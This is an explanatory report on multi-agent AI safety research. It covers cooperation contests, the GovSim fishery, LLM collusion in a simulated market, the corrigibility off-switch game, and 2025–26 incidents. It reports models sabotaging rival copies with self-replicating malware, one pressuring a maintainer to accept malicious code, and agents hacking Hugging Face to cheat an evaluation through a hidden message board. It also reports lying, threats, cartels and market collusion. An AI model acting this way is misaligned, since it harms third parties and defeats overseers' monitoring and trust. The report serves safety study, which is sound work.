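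The organisers wrote scenarios in five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over prices, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing games such as Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The teams could practise on some versions, but the final evaluation used 14 they had not seen. In some of these, most of the characters ran the team's agent and a minority were strangers, which tested whether the agent could keep cooperating when outsiders were present. In others, the team's agent was in the minority and had to pick up the group's habits.

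The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible score in each scenario, to 1, the best. The Foundation reports in its accounts that 15 entries beat the organisers' best baseline agent. Smith and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios, and found that only five agents clearly beat their "rational agent" baseline. Several teams' code made no clear difference or made the underlying model perform worse.

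The organisers had labelled each setting in advance with the skills they thought it needed. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score. But the labels overlap a lot. All five settings except haggling carry the persuasion label, so the estimate for persuasion may partly reflect whatever else makes haggling easier. Persuasion also most distinguished the best agents from the baseline, which is slightly awkward for a contest in cooperation because a persuasive agent can also manipulate.

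Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, which suggests they had fitted their code to those scenarios. The contest is decent evidence that clever code around a small model did not produce reliable cooperation with strangers in 2024, but it gives little indication of how much better the far more capable models of 2026 would do.

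### Scoring and spite

A contest meant to reward cooperation can end up rewarding agents for harming their opponents. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explains this in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (July 2026). Suppose that agents in a tournament occasionally get a chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, without losing any themselves and without the opponent finding out. An agent trying only to maximize its own points gains nothing by doing this. But if the prize goes to the highest-ranked agent, harming an opponent can improve an agent's rank, and may be worthwhile even if the agent has to give up a few of its own points.

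This incentive gets stronger as the number of competitors falls. With only two, one agent can rise only if the other falls, so a mixed-motive game becomes pure conflict. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few easy ways to hurt anyone, but could be larger in complex games.

Oesterheld's solution is to divide the entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only against members of its own, so it never gains by hurting an opponent. The tournament produces less information this way because each agent meets fewer opponents, about 20 instead of 39 when there are 40 entrants. Spectators could also undo the benefit by combining the two rankings and treating the highest scorer as the real winner.

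In most of the Concordia evaluation, the submitted agents played against characters that the organisers had written, which avoids the problem in much the same way. The final round is more vulnerable to it because the leading agents played one another and the organisers ranked them by relative performance, so a finalist could in principle have gained by spoiling its rivals' games.

### Sharing a lake

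Max Kleiman-Weiner's grant supports further work on environments such as GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim to test whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. In the best-known version, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

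If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *H* in total, it will hold 2(*h* − *H*) tons the next month, up to a maximum of 100. Starting from a full lake, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month, 50 in total, indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and in the third month they catch everything that is left.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for a full year in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most of the other models never succeeded, often ruining the resource in the first month. Conversation between agents reduced overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell to 33%.

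Agents did better with a hint based on "universalization", the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone acted as you do. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the hint's wording, which warns each agent that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. That amount is the sustainable limit, so the hint does some arithmetic for the agents as well as prompting them to think morally, and it's hard to know which helped.

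Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in the lake scenario, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In this version, each agent needs 7 units a round and starves if it cannot cover them from its catch or savings. With plenty of fish, the groups lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, averaged over the eight models. That looks like progress on the 53% that the best model achieved in 2024, though the rules differ and the earlier figure includes the two harder problems. The groups lasted without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs.

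Rehm then let the agents make laws. They could propose a rule as a short computer program, preview its effects and vote on it. With plenty of fish, the share of runs without starvation rose to 75%. This result is encouraging, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, lawmaking hardly helped. One run in 40 avoided starvation with it, and none did without it.

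The agents often proposed to save the group by exiling a member, then voted the proposal down. Rehm held more votes on slightly different versions of one of these proposed laws. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when the removal would come only in a later crisis. The gap remained when voters saw the full code, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

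Under severe scarcity, letting the models reason for longer raised the success rate to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), as did giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start. But Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group has expelled someone. All 11 successful groups with longer reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the 11 with a treasury kept all five. A benchmark that reported only the success rate would score these outcomes as equally cooperative.

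### Has the funding made a difference?

*Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) presents the Foundation's own assessment of its work up to the end of 2024. It consists mostly of counts of activities, such as events, fellowships, grants and contest entries. Tilli says that many of the funded projects had not finished and that it was too early to judge their long-term impact. This is reasonable for a charity that had been making grants for only a few years.

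The results the Foundation does report come largely from participants. In 2024, 74% of those who attended its summer school said it had increased their motivation to work on cooperative AI. People who choose to attend are likely to say this, and some would have entered the field anyway. The Foundation's work on the European Union's code of practice for AI is closer to an outcome. According to its accounts, later drafts included most of its proposed additions on risks from interacting agents, though this does not show that companies changed what they do.

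The Foundation's own test of neglectedness is harder to meet, because it depends on what would have happened without the money. The contests probably pass, since someone had to organise and pay for them. It is less clear whether GovSim does. The first GovSim results were published in April 2024, near the start of the Foundation's grant for further work, and Rehm, who works at Meta, later built on the environment. This suggests that the subject was attracting researchers from outside the Foundation's circle, which is good for the field but makes the Foundation's contribution harder to isolate.

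### The 2026 fund

On 11 June 2026 the Foundation announced a research fund with Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation), Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supported by Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers up to $10 million in total for research on the risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact on a large scale. That is roughly three times what the Foundation granted to institutions in 2023 and 2024 together. Google DeepMind justifies the focus on interacting agents in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) on the grounds that most safety evaluations still examine one model at a time.

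The call has four research areas. The partners want realistic testbeds, such as virtual marketplaces, and a better science of how large populations of agents behave and fail. They also want researchers to stress-test the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents will rely on when they deal with strangers, and to find ways to monitor whole populations of agents and limit the harm they do together.

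Projects last one or two years and fall into two budget tiers, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The fund could pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000. Schmidt Sciences manages the call's operations. This puts some distance between the applicants and Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in the agents they will study. Applications closed in August, and the partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* had listed no awards as of 9 September.

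## What can go wrong when many AI agents interact?

In February 2025 the Foundation published its first technical report, by Lewis Hammond, one of its researchers, and 43 co-authors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) surveys the dangers that arise when advanced AI agents interact and adapt to one another. It leaves out dangers that a single system would pose in much the same way, including an agent's misalignment with its principal.

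### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether we want them to cooperate. When we want agents to cooperate and they fail to, the failure is *miscoordination* if they have the same goal and *conflict* if their goals differ. When agents cooperate where we want them to compete or to check one another, the failure is *collusion*.

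Conflict here means any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another, so it includes an avoidable lawsuit or an overfished lake as well as a war. Some conflicts are rare only because people have limited time. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later, which few diners would bother to do by hand.

The researchers tested miscoordination with simulated cars. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American traffic rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another copy on Indian rules, which they described as telling drivers to pull over to the left. The two models then drove on a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. Another model described each scene in words, and the driving models chose actions such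 as changing lane or keeping their speed. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

The experiment's design partly caused this result, because the researchers taught the cars incompatible rules and gave them no chance to agree on one. Real cars would normally follow the rules of the country they are in. But each model followed a good rule, so a test of either one alone might have found nothing wrong.

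Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents can make worse. Simple pricing software may already collude. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition.

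### Collusion in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tests whether published rules can stop language models from colluding. It uses a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model that tries to maximise profit, sell the same two products. The models cannot message each other but can see past prices, quantities and profits.

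In the earlier experiment that the researchers set out to replicate, the firms are tempted to collude because they would earn more. One firm makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. The price of each product is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total quantity of that product on sale. If the firms compete in both products, the equilibrium price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm sells only the product it makes more cheaply, and acts as a monopolist, the price rises to 70, customers buy less, and each firm earns 1,800.

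Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the products between themselves, compared with what competition would produce.

| Condition | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) |
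|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the models' instructions | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Published rules with sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

A program enforced the published rules by checking public market data for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35–100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. The scheme is meant to deter collusion by making *pS* at least as large as the gain from colluding, where *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction and *S* is the sanction's cost to the firm. In the example above, colluding gains each firm about 356 a round, so if collusion is sanctioned half the time, each sanction must cost the firm at least about 711.

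The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The sanctions reduced the average grade in all six pairings. However, the program punished much the same signs the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to look competitive. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves may account for some of that. The threat of sanctions was rarely enough, since the program had to warn or punish a firm in 81 of the 90 runs. The researchers acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds and that a market with two firms leaves out much of real commerce.

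The models in the market without rules were supposed to maximise profit, and they found a good way to do it. So calling conflict and collusion "failures" can be misleading, because the word suggests that some component malfunctioned and needs repair. Hammond and colleagues' definitions largely avoid this problem, because they depend on the agents' objectives and on what we want from the agents. But whether something malfunctioned still matters for choosing a remedy, because a more capable model might just collude better, whereas a fine changes what is profitable.

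### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors, or mechanisms that can lead to these failures. Two of them, *information asymmetries* and *commitment problems*, are the obstacles from the court case and the lane change. Agents can also exploit an information advantage by deceiving others. In one simulated market, a trading agent trained only to make money learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders.

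Commitment devices also make threats credible, so rivals have a reason to hand decisions to AI agents that nobody can overrule. The Soviet Union did something similar during the Cold War when it built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated.

Other risks develop as agents influence one another over time. *Network effects* arise from the way agents are connected. To illustrate them, the researchers had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

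If the loss was steady, each rewrite removed about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite could easily overlook. The test doesn't distinguish falsehoods from omissions, and it has no comparison with human editors. It measured only accuracy, although Hammond and colleagues also present it as evidence about bias. For bias, they rely on a similar experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, who found that chains of models can reinforce gender stereotypes.

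*Selection pressures* determine which agents survive and spread. In one experiment, populations of language models played a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% among copies of Claude. It started at about 70% and declined among copies of GPT-4, and often fell below 60% among copies of Gemini. If companies copy whichever agents earn the most, they may spread aggressive or deceptive habits without intending to.

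*Destabilising dynamics* are feedback loops and other runaway effects among agents that respond to one another. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 30% more than the first seller. Each rule is sensible if the other seller's price stays fixed, but together they multiply the price by about 1.29 each round, so after 19 rounds it has risen more than a hundredfold.

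The last two factors are *emergent agency* and *multi-agent security*. Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has, as a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of it speculative and offer no case of a dangerous collective agent made up of advanced AI systems. They have better evidence on security. In one study, a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with looser ones each produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time when asked. An attacker who used both models succeeded 43% of the time.

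The researchers say their list may be incomplete and that the factors overlap. For example, they class the 2010 "flash crash", in which American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, under both network effects and destabilising dynamics. The list is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about a system than for calculating its risk.

### Does safety carry over from one agent to a group?

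The report's central claim is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe on its own. The claim applies to alignment and to other safety properties, such as *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies corrigibility mathematically. The paper starts with a single agent that is unsure whether its action would do good or harm. The agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is at least as good as acting, because the person will approve a good action and stop a harmful one.

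An agent gains less from waiting for a person who makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone the person is. The agent will wait if |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, which means it waits when its estimate is uncertain enough and the person is reliable enough.

A second agent can change this. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If one system is switched off, the other gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each is corrigible on its own. If both are switched on, each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2.

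Like the Stag Hunt, this game has two equilibria, one in which both systems wait and one in which both act. With these payoffs, a system will wait even if it thinks the other has only a one-third chance of waiting. But the paper counts a group as incorrigible if there is even one equilibrium in which an agent prefers not to wait. The example therefore shows that corrigible agents *could* act without approval, but not that they usually would.

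Agrawal and colleagues also find that if the value of both agents acting is the sum of what each action would achieve alone, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is. They describe this result as "knife-edge" because it began to break down in several cases where the actions affected each other's value. The condition may hold for two agents working on unrelated problems, but probably not for two defending the same cables.

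Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which groups of four agents, all running current models, chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17–36%. This is clear evidence that competence can fail to carry over from single agents to groups, although the task has little to do with safety.

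In another experiment, more relevant to safety, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, in some cases with self-replicating malware. The copies of Mythos 5 agreed on a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though they often locked each other out first. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

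Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual models. Its results only partly support this, because Mythos 5 did best in both experiments and Anthropic did not establish whether the reason was general ability or a difference in training. The sabotage experiment also lacks a comparison with a single agent, so the sabotage may not result from interaction between agents. A model that sabotages a rival copy might treat an obstructive person or a faulty program the same way.

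### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

The same uncertainty affects three real incidents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which the Foundation published in August 2026, William Anderson argues that the interaction between agents was important in all three.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used several Claude agents together in a cyber-espionage campaign. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the harmful purpose of the agents' combined work. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project during cybersecurity testing, to try to get malicious code accepted. Copies of the model in separate test runs had also coordinated with one another.

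A day later, OpenAI researchers described how their agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation they were taking. The agents set up a hidden message board, used it to share methods, and called themselves a "swarm". Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, but the agents eventually set it up again.

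Anderson thinks the swarm made the individual agents' misbehaviour worse by encouraging them to continue and giving them methods they might not have found alone. A competing explanation is that the individual models were at fault, and Anderson's own caveats partly support it. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and was using models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. In the espionage case, people supplied the harmful goal.

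Anthropic's research also gives mixed evidence on whether groups of agents are more capable attackers. The researchers had 45 coordinating agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, and compared them with agents that worked separately. The coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the coordinating agents used about four times as much computation and could search more of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, they found about the same number of flaws per unit of computation. Anderson replies that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination, because attackers have to act before the defenders respond.

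The two readings are partly compatible. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as assistants to other agents. That is a flaw in the individual model, but it does little harm until the model interacts with other agents. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. A situation that leads one copy to misbehave may lead thousands to do so at once, even if they never communicate. Running the same agents with and without a way to exchange messages would help distinguish these explanations. Outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack were still under way in late August.

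### Proposed responses

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups, developing secure ways for them to interact, and learning from fields that already manage such risks. Stock exchanges, for instance, halt trading when prices move too sharply. But the report almost entirely leaves out the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as helping people cooperate and spreading AI's gains more widely, so it is little help to a regulator deciding which restrictions would do more good than harm.

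The Foundation made more specific proposals in September 2026, after a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* is a memo that calls for five actions:

- **Identify:** give agents standard IDs and keep registries of models, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible.
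- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or give in to hostile influence.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which AI systems act.
- **Report:** set up ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

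These actions depend on one another. A court cannot hold anyone liable for an agent that nobody can identify. Hammond and colleagues point out that even when an agent has an ID, there may be nobody to hold liable if neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The Cournot experiment gives some support for combining monitoring with penalties, but its monitor had a complete public record of two known firms. Agents on the open internet can use private channels, and their owners can replace them under new names. If many containment systems react to the same signal, automatic containment could also add to the feedback loops it is meant to stop.

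AI companies seem to be starting to address the problem. Anderson reports that Anthropic's published safety documentation for its Opus 5 model includes basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The only other multi-agent test in such documents is Vending Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing businesses. In that test, Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Developers can therefore correct some of the group behaviour that tests reveal by changing how they train individual models.

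Governments have begun to look at the subject too. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) separates failures in how agents interact from failures in how organisations govern them. It also has a section on why governing many agents differs from governing one.
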